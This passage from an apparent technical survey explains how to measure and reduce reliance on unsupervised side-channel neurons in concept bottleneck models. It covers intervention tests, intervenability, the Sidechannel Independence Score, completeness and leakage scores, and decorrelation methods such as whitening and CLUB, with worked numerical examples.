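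The "true" labels can also contain errors. With photograph-level labels, inserting the "true" concepts lowered the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy from 47% to 37%, even though its output depends only on the concepts. This is probably because a network trained on thousands of these noisy labels averages out some of the errors. A drop in accuracy after corrections therefore does not prove that the model's output does not depend on its concepts.

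### Larger side channels weaken corrections

The number of unsupervised neurons matters too. Zabounidis and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 64 of them. On the birds with species-level labels and on the knees, the ordinary hybrid's accuracy with true concepts fell steadily as the number grew. On CIFAR-100 it peaked at around two neurons and then declined, presumably because the first few added missing information and the rest made it easier to duplicate the superclass.

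*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* extends the comparison to 500 unsupervised neurons, on a version of the bird data that keeps only 22 of the 112 concepts. Its intervention curves plot accuracy against the share of concepts corrected. With 20 unsupervised neurons and no special training for interventions, accuracy rose as more concepts were corrected, but with 500 it barely changed. Concept accuracy changed similarly in both models, so poor concept prediction does not explain the difference.

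The corrections contained plenty of information, since a linear classifier given only the 22 true concepts identified 85% of the birds, compared with 65% for a black-box network given the photographs. The paper's models can also update the unsupervised values when someone corrects a concept, but the failure at 500 neurons still occurred unless training included a loss for wrong answers after corrections.

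### Measuring overlap and concept importance

Intervention tests show the consequences of overlap. Checking how much the values in $u$ reveal about those in $c$ measures the overlap itself. Correlation is the simplest measure, but it detects only linear relationships. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent fair coin flips and $u$ is their exclusive or, $u$ has zero correlation with each concept even though the two concepts together determine it.

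Mutual information also detects relationships like this one. It compares the joint distribution of $c$ and $u$ with the distribution they would have if they were independent:

$$I(c;u) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(c,u)\,\|\,p(c)\,p(u)\big)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The result is zero only when $c$ and $u$ are independent. In the coin example it is one bit, which is all the information in $u$.

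For real networks, researchers have to estimate mutual information with an auxiliary model. In their 2023 paper, Zabounidis and colleagues checked how well such estimates predict accuracy after inserting true concepts. In hybrids with eight or more unsupervised neurons, the estimates accounted for 79–88% of the variation in that accuracy on CIFAR-100, 54–83% on the knee data and 31–60% on the bird data. Correlation accounted for at most 13% on CIFAR-100 and 29% on the knee data, though it did about as well as mutual information on the bird data. With only one or two unsupervised neurons, neither measure predicted accuracy well on CIFAR-100. Neither measure comes with a threshold below which a model is safe.

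*Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, the follow-up study by Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026), measures how much concept information the unsupervised neurons repeat. It separately measures how this overlap affects interpretability, the importance of the concepts in the model's predictions, and the effectiveness of interventions.

Overlap need not lead to reliance, but in practice the two seem to go together. Zabounidis and colleagues found significant overlap in ordinary hybrids across CelebA, CIFAR-100, the bird and knee datasets, and the animal photographs in Animals with Attributes 2. When they reduced the overlap, the models depended more on their concepts and responded better to interventions. High overlap is therefore a useful warning sign, but testing whether a particular model relies on the duplicate still requires changing $c$ or $u$.

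### Intervenability

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), condensed the response to corrections into one number, which they call intervenability. It is the average loss before an edit minus the average loss after it. Written for a hybrid whose unsupervised values stay fixed, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim \pi}\Big[\,L\big(f(\hat c,u),\,y\big) - L\big(f(c',u),\,y\big)\Big]$$

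where $\hat c$ holds the predicted concepts, $c'$ the edited ones, and $L$ is the task loss. A larger value means that edits help more. The distribution $\pi$ specifies which edits to make. The usual choice picks a random subset of concepts and sets them to their true values, but $\pi$ can also represent a strategy, such as correcting the most uncertain concepts first, or a human expert's actual edits.

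In the arthritis example, suppose the knee is healthy and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Both models start with a loss of 1.70. The doctor's correction lowers the concept-only model's loss by 1.50, to 0.20, and the hybrid's by 0.24, to 1.46.

The definition also works for networks without concept neurons. Laguna and colleagues train a probe, a small model that predicts the concepts from the values in one of the network's layers. To intervene, they search for values close to the original ones that make the probe predict the desired concepts, then pass these values to the rest of the network.

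Laguna and colleagues note that intervenability is loosely related to permutation importance, an older measure that shuffles a feature's values among inputs and records how much the loss grows. Swapping in another input's concepts is essentially this kind of shuffle. Intervenability and permutation importance can disagree sharply when a model's output depends only on the concepts and the model already predicts every concept correctly. Setting the concepts to their true values then changes almost nothing, so intervenability is close to zero, but shuffling them would ruin the model's accuracy. Intervenability measures how useful corrections are, so it depends on both the number of concept errors and how much the final layer uses the concepts.

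### Reading the final layer's weights

If the final layer is linear, one can compare its weights without running experiments. Debot and Marra compared the weights in their two CelebA models by listing the ten largest and adding up the absolute weights of the concepts and of the unsupervised neurons.

The weights do give the exact effect of an edit on the scores. For concepts between 0 and 1, no combination of edits can change the lead of class $a$ over class $b$ by more than

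$$\sum_i \big|W_{a,i} - W_{b,i}\big|$$

If the predicted class leads every other class by more than the corresponding sum, no correction can change the prediction. In the arthritis example, edits can change the logit by at most 0.3, so they cannot change the sign of a logit of 1.5. Only the differences between the classes' weights matter, so a concept with a weight of 5 for all 200 bird species has no effect on which species the model predicts.

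Weights are easy to misread as a measure of reliance, though, first because they depend on the scale of their inputs. In the arthritis model, the concept has 10% of the total weight. If the unsupervised neuron ranged from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a weight of 0.27 would give the same predictions, but the concept would then have 53% of the total weight. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its input removes this distortion.

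Correlated inputs cause different problems. If ten identical copies, each with a weight of 0.27, replace the single unsupervised neuron, the concept's 0.3 becomes the largest weight in the layer. A ranking would put the concept first, although the copies together still contribute nine times as much. A total for each group, like the one Debot and Marra used, avoids this mistake. But the weights don't show how $c$ and $u$ vary together. In the original model, both values are 0 for a real knee without bone spurs, and the probability drops from 0.82 to 0.18. The concept is therefore perfectly associated with the output, even though editing it barely changes the probability.

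When the final layer is a small network, a single weight no longer has a fixed effect. For example, a hidden unit might compute $\max(0,\, c - 5u)$, where $c$ is a concept and $u$ is an unsupervised neuron. The concept switches the unit on and off when $u$ is 0, but the unit stays off whatever the concept is when $u$ is 1. The weight on $c$ is 1 in both cases, so only testing the model on actual inputs shows how often the concept matters.

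### Edits that create unfamiliar inputs

One weakness of intervention tests is that an edit can produce a combination of concepts that never occurred in training. Breast color and underparts color usually go together in birds. If a user corrects the breast to yellow and leaves the underparts gray, the combination may not match any bird in the data. A linear final layer still responds in proportion to the edit, but a nonlinear network's response can be arbitrary.

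The size of an edit also matters, because setting a concept neuron to 1 may give the final layer an unfamiliar value if the neuron's activation never exceeded 0.7 in training. A common precaution, used in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, is to set an absent concept to the 5th percentile of its predicted probabilities in the training data and a present concept to the 95th.

Swapping in all the concepts predicted for another input keeps them consistent with each other, but not with $u$. Some of the lost accuracy may come from this mismatch rather than from missing information. The mismatch cannot easily explain the bird results, because only one of the two swaps greatly reduced accuracy. Both create the same kind of mismatch when the replacement values come from another photograph. The mismatch is a bigger concern when a study reports only one swap.

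Leakage can also distort the results. If the concept activations carry extra information learned in training, replacing them with the true concepts removes it, and accuracy can fall even when the final layer depends on the concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues avoided this through semi-independent training. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) develops an information-theoretic framework for such leakage.

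### Responding to corrections while still relying on the unsupervised neurons

Debot and Marra raise the more basic objection that a model's response to corrections depends on how much it uses the concepts, whether the edits resemble its training data, and its architecture. Only the first is related to reliance on the unsupervised neurons, and only partly, because a model can use its concepts heavily and still rely heavily on $u$.

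Suppose the arthritis model's logit is changed to $3c + 3u - 4.5$. With both values at 1, the probability is 0.82, and setting $c$ to 0 lowers it to 0.18, just as in the concept-only model. The correction therefore appears to work perfectly. But setting $u$ to 0 instead has the same effect. The model predicts arthritis only when the concept and an unnamed signal are both present, so a doctor who corrects a missed bone spur while $u$ is 0 will not change the diagnosis.

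On CIFAR-100, changing the hybrid's unsupervised values reduces its accuracy from 60% to 2%. Yet inserting the true superclasses raised its accuracy by 12 points, compared with 9 for the ordinary bottleneck, which has only its concepts to use. The gain from corrections therefore makes the hybrid look more dependent on its concepts than the ordinary bottleneck.

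## Scoring reliance by switching the unsupervised neurons off

Unlike an intervention, which changes the concepts, this test keeps the concepts and removes whatever the unsupervised neurons carry about the input. If the prediction stays the same, it did not depend on that information. Zabounidis and colleagues ran a similar test by swapping in unsupervised values from other inputs, but they recorded only accuracy. Debot and Marra compare the predictions themselves and compute a score from the comparison.

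### Normal mode and bottleneck mode

Debot and Marra run one trained model in two modes. Normal mode follows their general formula for hybrids, in which the factor $p(u \mid x)$ makes the unsupervised values depend on the input $x$. Bottleneck mode replaces that factor with a fixed distribution $p(u)$:

$$p_B(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,u} p(c \mid x)\; p(u)\; p(y \mid c, u)$$

The input can then affect the output only through the concepts.

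The obvious choice for $p(u)$ is the distribution of $u$ over the training data. Most hybrids compute exactly one vector $u$ per input, so this distribution is a list of one vector per training example. The exact calculation would require running the final layer once per vector, or more than 100,000 times for every test photograph in CelebA. Debot and Marra use the average of the vectors instead. This gives the same class scores as averaging the scores over the whole list if the final layer is linear, but the two can differ if it is a small network.

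They also use a learned stand-in, a single vector trained with the rest of the model, partly because of their rule-selecting model. Averaging the selector's choices still applies only one rule at a time, which limits bottleneck mode to what a linear layer could compute. With a learned stand-in, the model can apply all its rules to the concepts and answer yes if any rule does.

Debot and Marra use the learned version when they train with a penalty on reliance and the average otherwise. This makes the comparison slightly uneven, because a penalized model has run in bottleneck mode throughout training, while an ordinary hybrid first receives its average vector in the test.

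### The Sidechannel Independence Score

The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the two modes give the same prediction:

$$\text{SIS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(x_i) = \hat y_B(x_i)\big]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the prediction in normal mode, $\hat y_B$ is the prediction in bottleneck mode, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For an ordinary hybrid, the calculation takes four steps:

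1. Average the unsupervised values over the training data.
2. Run the model normally on each test input and record the prediction.
3. Run the final layer again with the same concept activations and the average unsupervised values.
4. Divide the number of matching predictions by the number of inputs.

None of these steps needs a label, so anyone with access to the model's internal values can compute SIS on unlabeled data from everyday use.

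In the living room photograph from earlier, the model wrongly gave "bed" an activation of 0.8, and its unsupervised neuron had a value of 1, so "bedroom" scored 4.4 against 1.4 for "living room". If the neuron's average is 0.2, "bedroom" scores 2.8 in bottleneck mode and still wins, so the photograph counts as a match. A second photograph with the same values, except that the model detects no bed, would count as a mismatch, because "bedroom" would win with 2.8 in normal mode but score only 1.2 in bottleneck mode and lose to "living room" at 1.4.

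The digit-addition models have 19 yes-or-no outputs, one for each possible sum from 0 to 18. If normal mode answers 9 and bottleneck mode answers 12, the modes disagree about the sum but still match on 17 of the 19 outputs. Averaging over outputs would score this as 89% agreement, so Debot and Marra count a match on this task only when all the outputs agree.

SIS is an estimate from a sample, and Hoeffding's inequality limits its error. For $n$ independent test inputs,

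$$P\big(|\text{SIS} - \text{SIS}_{\text{true}}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right side to 5% gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40 / (2n)}$. With 1,000 inputs, the margin is about ±4.3 percentage points. A margin of ±2 points takes about 4,600 inputs, and 20,000 inputs reduce it to about ±1. The inequality holds for any true score, so its margin is often wider than necessary. For a score near 95%, the normal approximation gives about ±1.4 points with 1,000 inputs. Neither margin includes differences between training runs, which is why Debot and Marra trained their models with three random seeds.

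### Interpretable representations and interpretable functions

Debot and Marra distinguish two properties that are often both called "interpretable". A model has an interpretable representation when its predictions depend on the named concepts, which SIS is meant to measure. It has an interpretable function when a person can understand how the final layer combines its inputs, as with a linear layer or a logic rule.

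A hybrid can have either property without the other. The linear layer that copies its answer from one unsupervised neuron has a readable function but does not use the concepts. If a small network used only the concepts, a doctor would know that the diagnosis came from the ten clinical findings and could correct them, but she could not see how the network weighed them against each other.

The two properties also conflict. Debot and Marra sort the existing designs by what they can compute in bottleneck mode. Hybrids with a network as the final layer and concept embedding models can represent any function of the concepts, but nobody can read that function. Sawada and Nakamura's model is readable but only as powerful as a linear layer, as is the Deep Concept Reasoner, a 2023 model that writes a new logic rule for each input. The model that selects from a learned set of rules is also readable,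 and only the number of rules limits what it can compute.

### Scores of models trained only for accuracy

Debot and Marra tested five designs: hybrids with a linear final layer, hybrids with a network as the final layer, concept embedding models, and the two rule-based models. On CelebA, the models predicted whether the person in a photograph is male, young or attractive from the other labeled attributes, which do not fully determine the answers. They also tested the models on MNIST-Addition, where the concepts are complete.

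In general, the most accurate versions trained without a penalty had low SIS. This is partly expected on CelebA, where the concepts are incomplete and the unsupervised neurons can supply some of the missing information. MNIST-Addition is a better test because its concepts are complete. Hybrids with a small network as the final layer still had low SIS there, even though others of the same design reached high accuracy without relying on the unsupervised neurons. So neither missing information nor a weak final layer can fully explain the low SIS.

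Like the linear hybrids, the rule-selecting model was either accurate or independent of its side channel, but not both. This was surprising because its rules can express the sum. When Debot and Marra replaced most of its rule learning with rules taken from decision trees, it came close to perfect on both accuracy and SIS, so the original model's problem was finding good rules.

These results cover two image datasets, and Debot and Marra list language as future work. Some of the disagreement between modes may also come from the average vector, which an ordinary hybrid never received in training.

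### What the accuracy gap reveals about reliance

Simple arithmetic, which is not taken from Debot and Marra's paper, connects SIS to accuracy. Let $A$ be the accuracy in normal mode and $B$ the accuracy in bottleneck mode. On inputs where the two modes agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so these inputs contribute equally to $A$ and $B$. The whole gap has to come from inputs where they disagree:

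$$|A - B| \le 1 - \text{SIS} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{SIS} \le 1 - |A - B|$$

SIS also cannot be below $A + B - 1$, because both modes are right on at least that fraction of the inputs, and they agree whenever both are right.

Take a yes-or-no task with $A = 80\%$ and $B = 70\%$. SIS could be anything from 50% to 90%, so the accuracy gap alone reveals little. Suppose SIS is 60%. The modes then disagree on 40% of inputs, and because there are only two answers, exactly one mode is right each time. The unsupervised neurons correct some of the bottleneck's predictions and spoil others. The two shares add up to 40 points and differ by 10, so they are 25 and 15:

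| | Bottleneck mode right | Bottleneck mode wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Normal mode right | 55% | 25% (corrected) |
| Normal mode wrong | 15% (spoiled) | 5% |

The unsupervised neurons change 40 of every 100 predictions but raise accuracy by only 10 percentage points. With more than two classes, the corrected and newly wrong predictions must be counted directly, because a prediction can also change from one wrong class to another.

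The upper limit holds for any two sets of predictions on the same inputs, so it also applies to the swap tests of Zabounidis and colleagues. The accuracy of their bird hybrid fell from 79% to 4% when they replaced its unsupervised values, so its predictions before and after the swap matched on at most 25% of the photographs. The same calculation gives at most 42% for CIFAR-100 and 74% for the knees. These limits show heavy reliance in a study that did not use the score, though they are not SIS values, because the replacements were not averages.

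The bird figures also show why $A - B$ is a poor measure of the capability that the extra neurons add. Removing their information lowers this hybrid's accuracy by 75 points, yet an ordinary bottleneck, trained from the start without them, reaches 75% accuracy. The hybrid is only four points more accurate, even though it depends on the extra neurons for nearly all its accuracy. A fair estimate of the gain therefore compares the hybrid with a separately trained bottleneck, since $B$ only measures how well this final layer performs without the information it learned to use.

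Some studies use only the gap. *ConceptTS* (2026), which forecasts several related time series at once, compares the average error of the full model with the error of its concepts alone. A larger relative gap means the model relies more on its extra channel. Forecasts are numbers, so two of them rarely match exactly and SIS does not apply directly. But errors can cancel here too. Suppose the true value is 10, the full model forecasts 12 and the concepts alone give 8. Both errors are 2, so the gap is zero. The average distance between the two forecasts, which is 4 here, would reveal the change.

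### Drawing the trade-off curve

A single model gives one pair of numbers, its SIS and its accuracy. To see how much accuracy a given reduction in reliance costs, researchers train many versions and compare the pairs. Here are five made-up models:

| Model | SIS | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 85% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% |
| 3 | 70% | 82% |
| 4 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 78% |

Model 4 beats model 3 on both SIS and accuracy, so there is no reason to choose model 3. The other four are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Plotting SIS against accuracy for those four gives the Pareto curve.

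The useful comparison is how much accuracy falls as SIS rises. Going from model 1 to model 2 raises SIS by 25 points and lowers accuracy by one point, so most of that reliance was unnecessary. Going from model 4 to model 5 raises SIS by 20 points and lowers accuracy by five. At SIS = 100% the two modes always agree, so the model's accuracy is also its accuracy using the concepts alone.

Debot and Marra drew such a curve for each design by combining three layer sizes with 13 strengths of the penalty on reliance, including zero. That makes 39 models per curve, and picking the best of them favors those that scored well by chance. With 1,000 test inputs and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of ±4.3 points for a single score and ±6.1 points for all 39 scores at once. Choosing the models on one set of data and plotting their scores on another avoids the bias. Repeating the curve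 with other random seeds, as Debot and Marra did in their appendix, also helps.

### Where SIS can mislead

SIS counts how often two modes give the same answer, but they can agree for reasons unrelated to the concepts. The following examples are constructed, not taken from published results.

If a model answers yes on 90% of inputs in normal mode and on every input in bottleneck mode, its SIS is 90%. The concepts do nothing in bottleneck mode, since the answer there never changes. The problem is that one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

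$$\kappa = \frac{\text{SIS} - e}{1 - e}$$

Here the expected agreement $e$ is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, so $\kappa$ is zero. A simpler precaution is to report how often each mode gives each answer.

A more awkward case is the arthritis hybrid from the previous section, with the logit $0.3c + 2.7u - 1.5$. Suppose that $u$ copies the concept "bone spurs" exactly and that half the knees have spurs. The average of $u$ is 0.5, so in bottleneck mode the logit is

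$$0.3c + 2.7 \times 0.5 - 1.5 = 0.3c - 0.15$$

This is 0.15 with spurs and −0.15 without. Both modes predict arthritis for the same knees, and SIS is 100%, but a doctor who corrects the concept cannot change the diagnosis. Fixing $u$ at its average removed the strong signal, so the weak one alone determined every prediction.

SIS also depends on how common spurs are. If 60% of the knees have spurs, the average of $u$ rises to 0.6 and the logit in bottleneck mode becomes $0.3c + 0.12$. The model now predicts arthritis for everyone in this mode, and SIS falls from 100% to 60% although the model's weights have not changed.

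Comparing probabilities helps detect reliance that SIS misses. For a knee with spurs, the hybrid's probability of arthritis is 0.82 in normal mode and 0.54 in bottleneck mode, but SIS doesn't count this difference because both are above one half. Replacing $u$ with real values from other knees also helps. In the balanced case, half of these values differ from the original, and each of those reverses the prediction, so the original and new predictions agree only 50% of the time.

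SIS can also be too low. Imagine an unsupervised neuron whose value is always +1 or −1, equally often, and a small network that computes the score

$$2c - 1 + 3\,(|u| - 1)$$

On real inputs $|u|$ is always 1, so the score is $2c - 1$ and the prediction depends only on the concept. The average of $u$ is 0, which no real input produces. In bottleneck mode the score becomes $2c - 4$, which is negative for every input, so SIS equals the share of inputs where the concept is absent. Using real values of $u$ instead of the average would have changed no predictions.

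The average vector and the swap thus fail in different ways, and running both takes little compute. When their scores differ sharply, probably either the final layer responds to the average unlike it does to any real input, or the unsupervised neurons repeat information already in the concepts.

### The completeness score

Three years before SIS, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), proposed a score for how much of the relevant information the concepts contain:

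$$C = \frac{I(y;\,c)}{I(y;\,c,x)}$$

The numerator is the mutual information between the label and the concepts. The denominator is the information that the concepts and the input together give about the label. A score of 1 means the concept set is complete, and 0 means the concepts are useless for the task. In CIFAR-100, the superclass gives 4.3 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify the class, so $C$ is about 0.65 if the class is clear from every photograph.

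To estimate the score, Havasi and colleagues train a hybrid and then a second, small network that infers the unsupervised values from the concepts alone. If $q(u \mid c)$ stands for the second network's estimate, then

$$C \approx \frac{H(y) + \mathbb{E}\,\log \mathbb{E}_{u \sim q(u \mid c)}\big[p(y \mid c,u)\big]}{H(y) + \mathbb{E}\,\log \mathbb{E}_{u \sim p(u \mid x)}\big[p(y \mid c,u)\big]}$$

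$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the input. The other terms are average log-probabilities of the correct label, which are negative, so each sum gives the reduction in uncertainty. The model uses only what the concepts imply about $u$ in the numerator and the real $u$ in the denominator.

Havasi and colleagues tested the score on the bird photographs and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict an early-warning score from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever" that fall into five groups, one for each vital sign. As they trained models with more groups of concepts, $C$ rose to 1. On the birds it reached 1 before the accuracy with true concepts stopped improving. They explain that some concepts describe things the photograph doesn't show, such as the color of a hidden belly. An annotator's label for the belly helps identify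 the bird, but leaving it out doesn't lower the score because the photograph never contained that information.

Their hybrids also performed much better than those of Zabounidis and colleagues. With $u$ inferred from the concepts, accuracy matched that of a model trained without unsupervised neurons. Interventions worked about as well as in a model trained on the full concept set, except on the bird dataset when the model had only one or two groups of concepts. Their unsupervised neurons took only the values 0 and 1, and the model predicted its concepts one at a time, conditioning each on the earlier ones. Either choice could have limited duplication, but the experiments do not separate their effects.

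Havasi and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance on the side channel indicates missing concepts. But the low SIS on MNIST-Addition shows that models can rely on the side channel even with a complete set of concepts. The score itself cannot detect such reliance, because it is defined only in terms of the data and does not change with the final layer's weights.

Debot and Marra give a case where this estimate also fails, even though it uses the model. Suppose the concepts fully determine the answer, but a linear final layer puts all its weight on one unsupervised neuron and none on the concepts. Since the answer follows from the concepts, the second network can predict $u$ from them exactly. The numerator then equals the denominator, so $C$ is 1 even though the final layer doesn't use the concepts. In bottleneck mode, $u$ is constant, so the model always gives the same answer and SIS would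 be 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task.

They make a similar point about the model that generates a new logic rule for each input. If five concepts are all true and the right answer is yes, the model could generate "yes if all five are true", "yes if the first is true" or simply "yes". All three rules give the right answer, and the completeness score can be high for each, even though the last rule uses none of the concepts.

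Replacing the fixed stand-in with $q(u \mid c)$ in bottleneck mode would let a linear hybrid solve XOR without any direct information from the input. Debot and Marra reject this because it puts a neural network between the concepts and the output, so nobody could read how the concepts led to the answer.

Accuracy can suffer from missing concepts or, as with exclusive or, from a final layer that is too simple. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) separates these two losses with an inequality:

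$$I(Y;\hat Y) \le I(Y;C) \le I(Y;Z)$$

$Z$ is the model's representation of the input, $C$ now stands for the concepts, and $\hat Y$ is the prediction of the best readable final layer. The right gap is the information that the concepts lack, and the left gap is the information that the final layer cannot use. For example, if the concepts are two fair coin flips and the answer is their exclusive or, the concepts contain the full one bit of information about the answer. The best linear layer gets three of the four cases right, but its prediction contains only 0.31 bits.

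### Leakage scores

Parisini and colleagues instead examine the concept activations. Their concepts-task leakage score measures unintended information about the label, and their interconcept leakage score measures unintended information about other concepts. They report that the two scores strongly predict how a model behaves under interventions, and do so better than existing alternatives. They also found leakage between concepts in concept embedding models, which leak some task information by design.

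A model can do well on SIS and badly on leakage, or the reverse. An ordinary bottleneck has no unsupervised neurons to switch off, so its SIS is always 100%. Havasi and colleagues trained one such bottleneck with very little weight on the concept loss. It got all of a bird's concepts right only 0.1% of the time, yet it identified the species 82.1% of the time, because its concept neurons had themselves become a side channel. A hybrid whose concept activations encode only the concepts, but whose final layer doesn't use them, would have no leakage and a low SIS.

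A high leakage score is not always a reason to reject a model. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that some leakage is benign and that a modified training objective can use it without reducing the model's accuracy or weakening its response to interventions.

| Question | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Do the concepts contain what the task needs? | Completeness score | Whether the final layer uses them |
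| Do predictions change without the unsupervised information? | SIS, checked with swapped values | Changes in probability; agreement due to one common answer |
| How many correct answers does this model lose without it? | Normal minus bottleneck accuracy | Corrected and spoiled predictions that cancel out |
| How much capability do the unsupervised neurons add? | Accuracy compared with a separately trained bottleneck | How far the hybrid depends on them |
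| What does less reliance cost? | Pareto curve of accuracy against SIS | Differences smaller than the sampling error |
| Do corrections improve the output? | Interventions and intervenability | Reliance that remains alongside the concepts |
| Do the unsupervised neurons repeat the concepts? | Mutual information between $c$ and $u$ | Whether the final layer uses the copy |
| Do concept activations carry more than their meaning? | Leakage scores | Reliance on separate unsupervised neurons |

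## Removing concept information from the unsupervised neurons

One way to make a hybrid use its concepts is to stop the unsupervised neurons from also encoding them. If $u$ contains no information about the concepts, the final layer can get that information only from $c$. The goal is for $c$ and $u$ to be independent, so that $p(c,u) = p(c)\,p(u)$.

CIFAR-100 shows how demanding this is. Describe each class by its superclass $s$ and its position $k$ among the five classes in that superclass. If $u$ is independent of $s$ and all 20 superclasses are equally common, then

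$$p(s,k \mid u) = p(s)\;p(k \mid s,u) \le \tfrac{1}{20}$$

so no final layer could identify more than 5% of images from $u$ alone. The ordinary hybrid still reached 59% when it received another image's superclass. Ordinary training therefore comes nowhere near independence, and in 2023 Zabounidis and colleagues compared three ways of enforcing it.

### Whitening both sets of neurons together

Whitening rescales and mixes a set of signals until each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. Zabounidis and colleagues apply it to the concept neurons and unsupervised neurons together. For each batch of training examples, they compute the covariance matrix of all $k + m$ neurons, with eigenvectors $D$ and eigenvalues $\Lambda$. They then transform each example's values $v = (c, u)$ using the batch average $\mu$:

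$$v' = D\,\Lambda^{-1/2}\,D^{\top}(v - \mu)$$

Take one concept neuron and one unsupervised neuron, both with mean 0 and variance 1, whose correlation is 0.8. The formula gives

$$c' = 1.49\,c - 0.75\,u \qquad\qquad u' = 1.49\,u - 0.75\,c$$

and $c'$ and $u'$ are uncorrelated. But each is now a mixture, and $u'$ still has a correlation of 0.45 with the original activation $c$. The method therefore works as intended only if training compares $c'$, rather than $c$, with the concept label.

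Computing the eigenvectors for every batch is expensive. Iterative normalization, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2019, approximates the result by starting from the identity matrix $P_0 = I$ and repeating

$$P_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(3P_t - P_t^3\,S\big)$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix divided by the sum of its diagonal. In the example, two rounds reduce the correlation from 0.8 to 0.42, and five rounds reduce it to less than 0.01. Zabounidis and colleagues note that too many rounds can disrupt training and mention two as a possible setting, which deliberately leaves some correlation in place.

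Whitening also removes correlations between the concepts themselves. This is a drawback when the concepts are correlated in reality, as breast color and underparts color are in birds, because two uncorrelated neurons cannot both match correlated labels exactly.

### Penalizing covariance

The second method leaves the neurons as they are and adds a term to the training loss. For a batch of $b$ examples, with concept values in the rows of $C$ and unsupervised values in the rows of $U$, it is

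$$\mathrm{Cov}_{CU} = \frac{1}{b}\,C^{\top}U \qquad\qquad L_{\text{cov}} = \sum_{i \ne j} \big(\mathrm{Cov}_{CU}\big)_{ij}^2$$

The first expression is a covariance if at least one set of values has an average of zero. Unlike whitening, the penalty allows concepts to correlate with each other.

One of the covariance penalty's two weaknesses is that it depends on the scale of $u$. If training divides $u$ by 10 and multiplies the weights in $W_u$ by 10, every prediction stays the same but the penalty falls by a factor of 100. Whitening prevents this by fixing every variance at 1.

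The other is the condition $i \ne j$. In the covariance matrix of a single set of signals, the diagonal contains variances, so it makes sense to leave it out. Here the diagonal pairs each concept with the unsupervised neuron of the same index. If the concepts are uncorrelated, each unsupervised neuron could copy its paired concept without penalty. If the experiments used the formula exactly as printed, this may partly explain the method's weak results.

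### Uncorrelated neurons can still reveal a concept

Even a perfect version of either method removes only linear dependence. Suppose a task has four classes in two superclasses, and the single concept $c$ is "aquatic mammal":

| Class | $c$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Independent neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dolphin | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Chair | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

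Within each superclass, $u_1$ and $u_2$ both average zero, so neither is correlated with $c$. But $u_1$ is nonzero exactly when the picture shows an aquatic mammal, so together they determine the concept. A linear final layer that scores the four classes as $u_1$, $-u_1$, $u_2$ and $-u_2$ classifies every picture correctly and gives the concept no weight.

The neuron in the last column is independent of the concept. It separates beavers from dolphins and chairs from tables, but it can't separate beavers from chairs, so the final layer has to use $c$.

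The uncorrelated code extends to all 100 classes of CIFAR-100. In principle it needs only two neurons, if the five classes of each superclass lie at equally spaced points on a circle and each superclass has a different rotation.

### Minimizing an upper bound on mutual information

To remove nonlinear dependence as well, Zabounidis and colleagues minimize the mutual information between $c$ and $u$. They use the contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB), which Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2020. An auxiliary network $q(u \mid c)$ learns to predict the unsupervised values from the concepts, and training has two parts:

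1. Fit $q$ by minimizing $-\mathbb{E}_{p(c,u)}\big[\log q(u \mid c)\big]$.
2. Change the hybrid to reduce the following quantity, along with its usual losses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(c,u)}\big[\log q(u \mid c)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(c)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p(u)}\big[\log q(u \mid c)\big]$$

The first term measures how well $q$ predicts $u$ from the concepts of the same input, and the second measures how well $q$ predicts $u$ from the concepts of an unrelated input. The difference is zero if the input's own concepts help no more than those of the unrelated input.

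When $q$ equals the true distribution $p(u \mid c)$, the difference exceeds the mutual information by

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(u)}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{p(c)}\,p(u \mid c) - \mathbb{E}_{p(c)} \log p(u \mid c)\Big]$$

This is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. So the quantity is an upper bound, and reducing it to zero removes all dependence.

The bound can be loose. Let $c$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $u = a\,c$ plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. The bound is then $a^2$ nats. At $a = 1$ that is 1.44 bits, more than the one bit a binary concept can contain, while the true value is about half a bit. Both are zero at $a = 0$, so minimizing the bound still moves the hybrid toward removing the concept information.

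An inaccurate $q$ is a more serious problem, because the guarantee then no longer holds. If $q$ ignores the concepts, both terms are equal and the estimate is zero however much $u$ reveals. A $q$ that models each unsupervised neuron separately can also miss dependence. Suppose $u_1$ is a coin flip, and $u_2$ equals $u_1$ when the concept is absent and differs from it when the concept is present. Neither neuron reveals anything on its own, so the estimate is zero, but the two together determine the concept exactly. An estimate of zero therefore does not rule out dependence between $u$ and the concepts. Sun and colleagues train their text-generating model with the same aim, but use an adversarially trained classifier in place of $q$.

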